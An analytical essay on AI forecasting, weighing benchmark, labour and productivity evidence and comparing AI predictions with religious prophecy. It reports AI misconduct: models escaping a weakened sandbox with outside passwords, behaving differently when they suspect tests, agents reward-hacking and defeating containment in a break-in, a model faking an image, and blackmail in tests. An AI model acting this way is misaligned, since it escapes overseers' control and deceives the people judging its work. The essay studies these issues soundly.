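Geoffrey Hinton's well-known mistake about radiologists shows how someone can be right about a technology and wrong about its effects. In 2016 Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, predicted that radiologists would no longer be reading scans within about five years. About a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans now have American approval, yet the number of radiologists is forecast to grow. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes Hinton's explanation that cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, and that he had based his picture of the profession on one former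 student who disliked dealing with people and only interpreted scans. These errors concerned the demand for scans and the work radiologists do, so a perfect forecast of the computers' accuracy would not have prevented them.

Economists expect similar obstacles on a larger scale. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a 2026 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, who put three scenarios for AI in 2030 to 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Only the AI experts expected the economy to grow by more than 4 per cent a year, even if AI progressed rapidly to something like AGI. Klement thinks they were partly promoting their own industry. Each group may also have been drawing on its own expertise, the AI experts on what such AI could do and the economists on how slowly firms reorganise. We can't use past test scores to tell which group is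 right, because both were assuming the same progress in AI.

Conditional questions like these, about what would follow if something else happened, may need a different skill from ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, they did significantly worse. People may not have the same weakness, but the result is a reason to test them before assuming that a good record on ordinary questions carries over to conditional ones.

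For catastrophe there is even less to go on. The tournament's results do favour the experts' view of AI progress, because they had given the Olympiad medal nearly four times the probability that superforecasters had. It might seem to follow that their estimate of extinction deserves more trust as well. But suppose that a superforecaster's 0.38 per cent combined a 75 per cent chance of superhuman AI by 2100 with a 0.5 per cent chance that such AI would then cause extinction:

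$$0.75 \times 0.005 \approx 0.0038$$

If rapid progress made this superforecaster certain that superhuman AI was coming, their estimate would rise only to 0.5 per cent, a sixth of the experts' figure. It would go much higher only if they also changed their mind about what such AI would do. Earlier arrival could also raise the risk from such AI, because there would be less time to make it safe and more years before 2100 in which something could go wrong, but scores on mathematics tests don't show by how much.

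In the tournament, people who did better on the near-term questions did not hold systematically different views about extinction. Their accuracy is therefore no reason to prefer the high estimates or the low ones. This is part of why Narayanan and Kapoor call such probabilities too unreliable to guide policy.

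## What today's AI systems show about later ones

If transformative AI is a decade or two away, AI should probably already be answering test questions, completing whole pieces of paid work, and helping to develop better AI. If the transformation will be gradual, productivity should also be rising. Sceptics who think test scores are a poor guide to real work should expect much slower progress on real work than on tests.

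*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a stricter view. AI has improved quickly at programming because a computer can check the answers, so the post calls METR's results "in no way evidence" of progress in other fields. One reader replied that such results are evidence, even if not strong or definitive. The post used the word to mean rigorous studies that other researchers have confirmed and that a government could base a policy on. In the ordinary sense of the word, the reader is right unless programming and other work improve for entirely unrelated reasons.

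### Paid freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI's progress extends beyond work that a computer can score. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them bought from freelancers, in fields including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The projects took the professionals a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200.

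An AI agent receives the client's brief and the necessary files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The evaluators agreed with each other 94 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private, which makes it hard for developers to train models on them.

In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on six of the projects, or 2.5 per cent. These were cheaper than average and made up only 1.2 per cent of the total price. Many failures were basic. Agents delivered corrupt files, an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one, and pictures of a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next.

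The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a best result of 15.8 per cent in July 2026, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Some of this increase came from a better setup for the agents. By July each agent had a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours for a project, and a second AI that criticised its drafts. The figures are therefore a poor measure of how much the models alone improved. This matters less for predicting how AI will affect paid work, since customers can use such setups too.

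The result counts heavily against the claim that AI is improving only where a computer can check the answers. When the Center for AI Safety had an AI judge the projects, the AI judge accepted 17.9 per cent of the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while people accepted 6.3 per cent. In one project GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and its 3D model was crude. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program, which AI still does badly.

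The index also shows that a time horizon is a poor guide to work in general. Agents were no less successful on projects that had taken people longer. They could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but in minutes they finished some digital art that would have taken a person hours. METR's figure of 27 hours therefore does not mean that AI can do half of all jobs of that length. The index leaves out work done with a team or in conversation with a client, so even a score of 100 per cent would not show that AI could replace most office workers.

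Nor would a client save 41 per cent by using an agent that succeeds 41 per cent of the time. Suppose an attempt costs $150, which was the limit for Fable 5 in July, and the client hires a freelancer whenever the agent fails. If the agent is equally likely to succeed at any price, the average cost of a $200 project is

$$150 + 0.587 \times 200 \approx 267$$

dollars, so the client would do better to hire the freelancer at once. On a project that costs $633, the average in the index, the same plan costs about $522 and saves 18 per cent, less whatever it costs to check the agent's work. If an attempt cost only $15, the $200 project would come to about $132. A fall in price could therefore make agents worth using for a great deal of work without any improvement in what they can do.

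### Research on AI itself

OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, but their success varied widely by kind of work. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them, and 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, relays the company's warning that some of the rise since March may reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over. If researchers have learned what agents are good at and choose tasks accordingly, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same.

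Self-improvement also needs new ideas, and people still supply most of them. OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, those who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's programming agent. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. This is weak evidence in the proponents' favour, since it rests on a few people's recollections of two models released about two months apart.

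*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes how Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues tested agents on whole research projects. They gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agents' results for both questions and rejected them. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. When the agents found faults while reviewing their own work, they added caveats instead of changing their approach.

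Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the agents' papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. But some of the failures did not depend on the reviewers' preferences. The agents ignored a strict length limit and stopped after spending less than half of their budget for using AI models. Better training might well fix such faults, but it is less clear that training would teach an agent to recognise when a line of research is unproductive.

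### Productivity

Tests of AI working alone do not show how much it helps people, which is what matters first for the economy. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. On average, tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

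Sceptics often cite this trial, but it covers only one kind of work, and its tools are now old. According to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which predate the recent acceleration. They also knew their code unusually well, which left less for an AI to add. The gap between how much they believed AI helped them and its actual effect may stay relevant longer than the trial's other results, because it casts doubt on any survey that asks people how much AI helps them.

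METR, which ran the trial, began another in August 2025 with more programmers and newer tools. In February METR (2026) announced that the new data were unreliable, mainly because more programmers had refused to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, calculated that AI had made the remaining participants 6 per cent faster on average, and the one who gained most 25 per cent faster. The true average was probably higher, since those who refused are likely to be those AI helps most. Birchtree's *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's conclusion that AI probably helped more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much. The refusals show that programmers value AI, but after the first trial that can't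 be treated as a measurement of how much faster it makes them.

A similar gap appeared in METR's study of Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that staff using the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the staff's answers very weak evidence because they came from quick polls and because faster individuals do not make a whole company faster to the same degree.

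Both figures could still be roughly right. Suppose that AI makes 55 per cent of the work 12 times faster and does nothing for the rest, such as waiting for experiments to finish. The total time falls to

$$0.45 + \frac{0.55}{12} \approx 0.50$$

of what it was, so research goes about twice as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, research would go only 2.2 times as fast, until AI took over some of the remaining 45 per cent as well. The same arithmetic applies to any business that gives only part of its work to AI.

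In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published in November 2026, the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent, a small effect for such a large investment because most of the money goes on imports. The accompanying rise in the stock market brings the total to about 0.6 per cent. Furman calls the signs that AI is raising productivity "debatable and not large".

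The 0.6 per cent is not a sign of a transformation, since construction and high share prices would raise GDP for a while even if AI were useless. Productivity is the better indicator, and its weakness is evidence against a gradual transformation already well under way. But we should not expect a large rise in productivity yet, even if AI is very useful to its customers. They pay OpenAI and Anthropic $100 billion a year. If they gain five times that amount, the gain is still less than half a per cent of the world's output, and economists could easily miss it among ordinary economic fluctuations.

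### Whether good behaviour carries over

Predictions of catastrophe depend on how AI will behave as well as on what it can do. People who conclude that superintelligence would be safe because a chatbot is helpful, or deadly because a chatbot blackmailed someone in a test, are assuming that behaviour carries over to new situations and to much more capable models. Researchers have begun to study both assumptions.

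In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic experimented with alignment training, which is meant to make an AI act as its developers intend. They trained older Claude models to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' misbehaviour to about zero on a test in which they faced fictional dilemmas themselves, even though advising someone else is a very different situation. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its results on the test but not on separate audits.

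Good behaviour can therefore carry over a long way, but you can't tell from a good score whether it has. Jack Lindsey gave a less encouraging account in December 2026, when writing about the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since the first describes methods that worked in an experiment and the second describes a wider experience of trying. Together they make it hard to be sure that training will produce the character developers want, or that it can't.

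These findings concern new situations, but Anthropic has also run tests that provide evidence about stronger models. The tests used a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep an AI away from other systems. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and set models more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could complete only by escaping. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. The most capable of the three behaved best, whereas we would expect it to behave worst if misconduct simply grew with ability.

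However, Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 also voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic admits that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Imagine that Mythos 5.2 is just as inclined to escape as Mythos 5 was, but never does so when it suspects a test. To bring the rate down from 39 to 3.1 per cent, it would have to suspect a test in a share *r* of the tasks such that

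$$(1 - r) \times 0.39 = 0.031$$

which makes *r* about 92 per cent. If the model suspects tests much less often than that, then its inclinations must have improved as well. Anthropic can count how often a model mentions its suspicion, but a model might also recognise a test without mentioning it.

Yudkowsky and Soares care most about the situation in which an AI is too powerful for people to stop. No experiment has shown how an AI behaves in that situation, and none could do so safely.

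### The charge that nobody can test the theory

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI trained by present methods to develop preferences very different from ours, and to kill everyone once it is powerful enough to do so. Barnett and colleagues call this theory "functionally unfalsifiable". They argue that a theory about how training works should predict something about the systems we already have, and that this one makes testable predictions only about superintelligence. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand to see a hostile superintelligence.

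Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence from present systems in an online appendix to their book. They list cases such as Claude Opus 4 attempting blackmail, Grok making antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT becoming excessively flattering after an update. They say that a theory of "alien drives" predicts such behavior. Barnett and colleagues answer that flattery, blackmail and antisemitism are all too human, and also rare among the millions of conversations people have with AI every day.

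Barnett and colleagues object even more to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares call a chatbot's friendliness weak evidence about its motives, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that we could suspect anyone on those terms, including a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office and might be planning to poison everyone. The comparison is a little unfair, because we trust the co-worker partly because of long experience with other people, and we have no such experience with superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky and Soares are also right that training a model to sound friendly makes its friendliness less informative.

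Still, Yudkowsky and Soares cannot count bad behaviour as evidence for their theory unless good behaviour would have been evidence against it. Suppose that serious misconduct in present models had a 90 per cent chance of appearing if their theory is true and a 60 per cent chance if it is false. Seeing it multiplies the odds of the theory by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Seeing none would have multiplied them by 0.1/0.4, or a quarter. With so many people using AI, a few alarming incidents were almost certain to occur on any theory, so a list of six kinds of incident is weak evidence. It would be more useful to know how often such incidents happen and whether they become more or less common as models improve.

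The argument by Barnett and colleagues has a similar weakness. They say that AI's misconduct fits a theory of "human drives" better, but people have done nearly everything that an AI might do, so this theory is hard to refute too. It is also not particularly reassuring, because people have committed mass murder.

Some defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a claim can be true even if nobody can test it early. If an AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win, there might be no warning, so a lack of warning wouldn't prove that AI is safe. They are right, and nobody should reject the theory merely because it is hard to test. But this doesn't justify Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence. To know that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, someone would need to understand in detail how training produces preferences, and anyone who understood that should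 be able to predict something about the models developers are training now. The reply is a much better defence of someone who gives catastrophe a 10 per cent chance, because that person claims to know much less.

Others point out that proponents have made risky predictions about what AI could do. Many of them expected general-purpose AI that acts on its own to arrive within their lifetimes when most people did not, and today's agents have largely proved them right. Their predictions could also fail. According to thezvi, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to make progress 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, which is well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

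That is a good answer to anyone who says that proponents never risk being wrong, but not to Barnett and colleagues, who also expect very capable AI. If both sides predicted capable agents, the arrival of such agents is about equally likely on either view, so it gives little reason to prefer one. The two sides disagree about how such AI will behave, and Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to predict that models as capable as today's would be so easy to make friendly. A theory that only concerns superintelligence did not have to predict this, but then its supporters can't count the success of present agents as evidence for it.

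The last reply is that if two theories agree about everything observed so far, those observations can't be used to choose between them. So if the fears of Yudkowsky and Soares are untestable for now, so is the expectation that superintelligence will be safe. This is logically correct, and Barnett and colleagues tend to overlook it. They treat the good behaviour of present models as evidence for their side, although their opponents also expect a weak AI to behave well most of the time. When the evidence doesn't favour either side, people have to rely on their priors and on how plausible they find each argument, and neither side should be very certain.

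But the two theories disagree about some of what we could observe before superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers will get only one try, because methods developed on AI too weak to kill everyone must work the first time on AI that could. Barnett and colleagues expect no sharp line between the two kinds of AI. They compare future AI to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which cannot take over the world. They argue that AI will spend a long time in that middle range, and that people will find and correct problems, as OpenAI did from GPT-1 to GPT-5.

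The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 may be an early case from this middle range. METR investigated in August and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how their test was scored. The incident fits the view of Barnett and colleagues, who had named reward hacking, in which an AI scores well without doing what its developers wanted, as one of the most plausible risks. It also fits their opponents' view, since the agents pursued an aim nobody had intended and defeated the measures meant to contain them. To tell the theories apart, we need to know whether OpenAI's corrections will still work on its next few models.

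### Where the rival views now differ

Kapoor and Narayanan plan to repeat their research test with newer models, which should help decide between two views. If present methods will soon produce AI that improves itself, reviewers should begin accepting agents' papers within a year or two. But if AI needs a new discovery to gain good research judgement, rejections should continue even after agents can do almost every task that a computer can score. The test would be fairer if the reviewers also read papers by people and did not know which were which.

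National statistics will be slow to show whether businesses are adopting AI quickly, but freelance work could show it sooner. If agents can eventually do nine in ten of the index's projects acceptably and cheaply, people who expect rapid adoption should predict that freelancers' earnings from such projects will collapse within a couple of years. People who think habits and organisations change slowly should expect many clients to keep paying people. Freelance clients can switch more easily than a hospital or government department, so if even they are slow, the rest of the economy is much less likely to transform rapidly.

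Resolving the dispute about behaviour requires records of what agents do in real use, where they have less reason to suspect a test. If Barnett and colleagues are right, serious misconduct should become rarer in real use too as developers correct each model's faults. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, corrections that look successful in tests should fail more often as models become more capable, and agents should get better at hiding what they do. Developers could check this by giving the same alignment training to a series of increasingly capable models and auditing each one in situations unlike those in its training.

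A supporter of Yudkowsky and Soares could still say that a sufficiently clever AI will behave perfectly until it is sure of winning. But AI systems misjudge their own abilities, as agents did when they submitted unfinished projects for the Remote Labor Index. If many agents want power and are waiting for a chance to seize it, some should therefore try too early and fail. The longer agents have real opportunities and none makes such an attempt, the less likely this claim becomes.

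## The comparison with religious belief

Barnett and colleagues call the theory of Yudkowsky and Soares untestable and describe the pair's method as "more theology than science", meaning that the two reason as theologians do. Many other critics compare belief in transformative AI with religion, but they mean different things. Some mean that it is a religious story, in which a godlike being arrives to save or destroy us. Others mean that it grew out of Christian ideas, or that it gives its believers what a religion gives, such as a community, leaders and a hope of escaping death. A belief could fit all these descriptions and still be true, so none of the comparisons counts against the prediction without further argument.

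### A being that saves or destroys

*Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) gives the most detailed account of how stories about AI resemble religious ones. Geraci, a scholar of religion, identifies three elements in early Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and hope that people will receive purified bodies to live in it. He finds the same elements in popular books on robotics and AI, whose writers are frustrated by the limits of bodily life and look forward to moving human minds into machines. He takes no position on whether any of this will happen.

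In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on Idle Words, the programmer Maciej Ceglowski treats the resemblance to religion as a reason for doubt. He says the AI that people imagine knows everything, can do anything, and is either benevolent or a devil. By his count, it also offers four routes to immortality, including medicine that keeps the body young and reconstruction of the dead from other people's memories. He asks his audience to imagine that robed strangers come to the door and argue that a UFO will visit Earth in two years. Even someone who can't find a mistake in their argument, he argues, should not join them.

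Briggs (2022), in *The AI messiah*, turns this into an argument about base rates. He imagines a man who says that God is coming, perhaps in 200 years but perhaps in 20, and that people will have heaven on earth if they prepare and will all die if they don't. Briggs thinks that most arguments for spending heavily on AI safety research have this form. He gives such arguments almost no weight because people have heard many claims like the man's, and all of them have been wrong so far. As with taw's success rate of zero, the result depends on which claims are included in the reference class.

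One reader replied with three warnings that would have sounded just as wild but been right. In 1942, a physicist warns that atomic weapons are coming and might end humanity. In January 2020, a doctor wants to lock down a province because of a disease with an unknown death rate. In 1519, a scout tells the Aztec emperor that strangers have landed in giant boats. The emperor could have pointed out that his priests' prophecies had always failed, but the Spaniards would still have destroyed his empire. The reader thought conquest was the closest analogy to AI because small groups with better technology overwhelmed much larger societies.

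Briggs answered that he had a narrower class in mind, in which a godlike creature is coming and will bring either heaven or death, depending on what we do first. That excludes the pandemic, because heaven was not one of its possible outcomes. Another reader thought that European conquest still fitted the part about death well. The nearest case this reader could think of for the part about heaven was the American fleet that pressed Japan to open its ports in the 1850s.

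Narrowing the class keeps its record of failure intact but makes that record less informative. As the first reader pointed out, most religions do not have a saviour who is about to return, and Christianity accounts for many of the stories about one. A hundred failed prophecies based on readings of the same book are closer to one repeated mistake than to a hundred independent failures. They also failed for a reason that may not apply to AI, since the book contained no information about the date. A third reader asked what we should think if prayers to the approaching god already worked, worked better every year, and had earned companies billions. It would then be foolish to ignore the god. This is a good answer about what AI will be able to do, but it is less useful for judging whether the result will be heaven or death, because people could have their prayers answered without learning what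 the god wants.

A prediction's resemblance to a religious story is evidence against it only if true predictions are less likely than false ones to resemble religious stories. Early predictions about atomic energy had a strong resemblance. In 1904 the chemist Frederick Soddy, who had studied radioactivity with Rutherford, warned that anyone who learned to release the energy in atoms would have a weapon that could destroy the Earth. A few years later he wrote that the same energy could make the world "one smiling Garden of Eden". Nobody yet knew how to release it. Atomic bombs and nuclear power stations were later built, though the paradise Soddy described did not follow. Ceglowski himself remarks that modern physics would have sounded like pure mysticism to a seventeenth-century alchemist.

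Suppose that 60 per cent of false predictions of enormous change come with a story of salvation or doom, and 30 per cent of true ones do. The likelihood ratio is then one half, so someone who gave a prediction a 10 per cent chance should lower that to about 5 per cent on learning that it comes with such a story. Lowering it to one in a thousand would require these stories to be more than a hundred times as common among false predictions as among true ones. Nobody has counted how common they are, but a ratio that extreme is hard to defend, because the prediction of atomic energy came with such a story and was true.

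Earlier fears about technology might be a fairer reference class than religious prophecy. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming among the things people expected to destroy civilisation, and concludes that the demand for such apocalypses is much greater than the supply. It also accepts that people should judge each prediction on its own reasoning. Global warming has not destroyed civilisation, but anyone who rejected climate modellers' measured projections because of the apocalyptic ones would have been wrong. Of 17 projections that modellers published from 1970 onwards, all correctly predicted warming and ten closely matched the amount.

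### Descent from Christian ideas

Some critics argue from history. Fisher and Severini cite the essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn, who finds strong echoes of the French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin in writing about the singularity, and possibly a direct link. Teilhard, who died in 1955, believed that evolution was merging human minds into a single global mind, which would finally unite with God. His friend Julian Huxley, a biologist, wrote the introduction to the English edition of his best-known book. Huxley also popularised the word "transhumanism" for the idea that people can use science to overcome their biological limits.

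The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres emphasise a different origin. They argue that the transhumanism behind much enthusiasm for AI owes less to science than to a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism and to a new form of eugenics. Huxley was also a president of Britain's Eugenics Society. They call this family of movements TESCREAL, an acronym that begins with transhumanism and ends with longtermism, the view that influencing the distant future is a key moral priority. Wallens (2026), in *Red Lines*, applies the idea to this year's warnings of catastrophe and argues that they conceal the reactionary aims of the people who run technology companies.

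A belief's origin can undermine it only if whatever produced the belief was unconnected with whether it is true and the believer has no independent support for it. Someone who thinks it is noon because a stopped clock shows twelve has no good reason to think so. If they then see that a working clock also shows twelve, they do have a good reason, even though the belief came from the stopped clock.

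Physicists have had a similar dispute. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle, who rejected the theory, thought it attracted people because it resembled the opening of Genesis. He may have been right about some of them. But in 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported faint radiation from every part of the sky, as the theory had led physicists to expect, after which people's original reasons for liking the theory hardly mattered.

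By this standard, descent from religion is a serious objection to some of Kurzweil's beliefs. According to Fisher and Severini, he thinks that intelligence will spread from Earth until it saturates the universe, and he calls the singularity our "destiny". When a film-maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." No measurement supports the idea that the universe has such a purpose, so the influence of Teilhard and his predecessors may best explain why people believe it. The objection has little force against a forecast based on METR's time horizons or the Remote Labor Index, because those results don't depend on Teilhard's ideas.

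But one person can hold both kinds of belief and use the first to fill gaps in the second. Fisher and Severini suspect this even of Bostrom, who treats superintelligence only as likely. They argue that his 2014 book on the subject shows how a belief that history has a direction may slip into a more cautious argument. It is therefore reasonable to ask proponents for a reason to expect continued progress other than that it has always continued.

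Fear of intelligent machines also has literary roots. In *Prospect*, the science writer Philip Ball traces it from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers wipe out humanity. These stories may explain why journalists find the idea so easy to picture, but they were not based on knowledge of real AI, so they are not evidence for or against the danger.

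### Community, authority and comfort

A third comparison concerns what the belief does for the people who hold it. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, gives examples that are literally religious. One is Way of the Future, a church that the self-driving car engineer Anthony Levandowski registered for the worship of a godhead based on AI. Levandowski closed it in 2021 and announced its return in 2023, saying that a couple of thousand people were joining him. *Wenn Technologie zur Religion wird*, an article in the magazine of the German newspaper taz, describes another church, the Church of AI, which wants to create an AI agent to support, care for and control its members.

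These churches are tiny, and few forecasters are involved with them. Epstein considers an episode on the forum LessWrong more influential. In 2010 a user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence, wanting to exist as soon as possible, might torture people who had known it was possible but not helped create it. The idea, which Epstein calls an AI version of hell, is known as Roko's Basilisk. It distressed some readers, and Yudkowsky, who had founded the forum, banned discussion of it.

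The anthropologist Beth Singler examines the same episode in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* The title refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that believing in God is prudent because the reward for being right is infinite. Singler treats the expectation of a superintelligence with its own will as "implicit religion", meaning religious patterns among people who consider themselves secular. She finds this especially striking on a forum whose members aim to perfect human reason and look down on religion.

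Epstein's explanation is that people fear death and events they can't control, and that some nonreligious people want a story large enough to distract them. If that shaped forecasts, we might expect people to predict that AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives, but Armstrong and Sotala found no such pattern. The explanation also fits hopeful beliefs about AI better than fearful ones, since the belief that AI will soon kill everyone isn't obviously comforting. Epstein could answer that any grand story is comforting, even one that ends badly, but then the theory would fit whatever people believed about AI.

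Other critics are more concerned with authority. Ball complains in Prospect that the public treated the physicist Stephen Hawking's warnings like those of a guru. When Hinton told a television interviewer in September 2026 that a greater than 10 per cent risk of extinction was "not unreasonable", the interviewer expressed only amazement. Ball thinks journalists assume the people who build AI must know best, and rarely ask where their numbers come from.

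That deference has limits. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, recalls asking, at a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, why people who protest against data centres have so little in common with people who fear extinction. The audience laughed. Marx has called the apocalyptic scenarios a science-fiction storyline that makes AI companies' products sound more powerful, and taz also considers most predictions of doom to be marketing. Wennerberg is willing to assume that safety researchers mean what they say. That seems right about many of them, including some who have given up well-paid jobs at AI companies. But the accuracy of a forecast doesn't depend on whether the people making it are sincere or have an interest in exaggerating.

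What a belief does for people matters most when their word is the main evidence for it. A reply to Briggs illustrates this with a doctor. A patient who takes a medicine on the doctor's recommendation relies on the doctor's judgement, so it matters how the doctor reached it. If the patient can read the trials, the doctor's motives matter much less. Similarly, a forecaster's membership of a close community is a reason to discount their opinion, but it does not change the results of a benchmark.

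Many people rely on opinion. Another reader of Briggs's essay had asked people who worked on AI risk, or were interested in it, why they thought it was so important. One of the first answers was often that a lot of smart people were very worried. This is a weaker reason than it appears if those smart people are relying on one another. Suppose one person's considered agreement has a likelihood ratio of two. If five people each worked it out for themselves, their combined ratio would be 32, but if four of them trusted the fifth, it would still be two. Nobody can tell from a petition or a survey how much of the agreement is independent, so the comparison with religion is a useful warning.

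### Reasoning like theologians

Barnett and colleagues use "theology" to describe how Yudkowsky and Soares build elaborate theories about ultra-powerful beings that do not exist, support them with long chains of abstract reasoning, and explain the main ideas in parables instead of defining them. They do not mean that the arguments sound religious or are simply wrong. They would not call belief in a flat Earth theological, for example, because it at least starts from observation. In the chapter that sets out the central argument, they count about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 on an imaginary AI company, but effectively no research on real systems. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the only alternative to extinction is to solve the problem completely, with no possibility of muddling through.

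Ceglowski had made a similar complaint in 2016, when he called the study of AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because it was interesting to think about and impossible to test. He also argued that people who trust conclusions they reach through a long chain of abstract reasoning are the wrong people to run a culture.

Long chains deserve suspicion for a simple reason. If an argument has ten steps, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being right given the steps before it, the chance that all ten are right is

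$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

Each step may look convincing even though the whole argument is more likely than not to fail. The conclusion could still be true for some other reason, so its probability may be higher than 35 per cent, but nobody should be nearly certain of it from this argument alone.

However, reasoning about something nobody has seen is not always theology. Before anyone had set off an atomic bomb, physicists calculated that one would not ignite the atmosphere. Ceglowski opens his talk with this calculation and accepts it because the physicists understood the laws of nuclear reactions well. Their reasoning was sound because others had tested its steps separately.

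People can now test some steps in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in this way. In 2016 there were no general-purpose AI agents to experiment on, but developers now routinely test how theirs behave, so Ceglowski's comparison with string theory is partly out of date. The steps that still depend on pure reasoning are about what happens once an AI is too powerful to stop, and they are what makes the conclusion so extreme. The parables illustrate claims without providing evidence for them, so a reader who finds the aliens persuasive still needs evidence from elsewhere.

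This charge is also narrower than its wording suggests. Barnett and colleagues direct it only at Yudkowsky and Soares, and are themselves proponents of the idea that transformative AI is coming. So someone can accept everything they say about theology and still expect AI to transform the economy within decades.

### When prophecies fail

People who compare AI forecasters with prophets often expect the forecasters to behave as prophets do when a predicted date passes without incident. They usually cite *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The psychologists and their paid observers secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife. Martin said that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and would rescue her followers the day before.

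No aliens or flood came. According to the book, Martin then received a message that the flood had been called off because the group had spread so much light, and the members, who had previously avoided publicity, began eagerly seeking converts. Festinger explained such behaviour by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when a belief conflicts with something else they know. Believers who have given up their jobs and reputations may find it easier to persuade others than to admit they were wrong.

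Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, uses Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that this account is false and that the researchers knew it. Martin's followers had been spreading her message for months before the flood was due, by writing to editors, publishing in magazines and pressuring visiting teenagers. *When Prophecy Fails* treats similar events differently depending on when they happened. It places the hour or more that Martin spent explaining her beliefs to a salesman of cemetery plots in early December in a period of little recruitment, but presents the hour and a half she spent with an air force sergeant on 18 December as an example of the new enthusiasm. Kelly also finds that Martin recanted after the prophecy failed and that the group soon dissolved.

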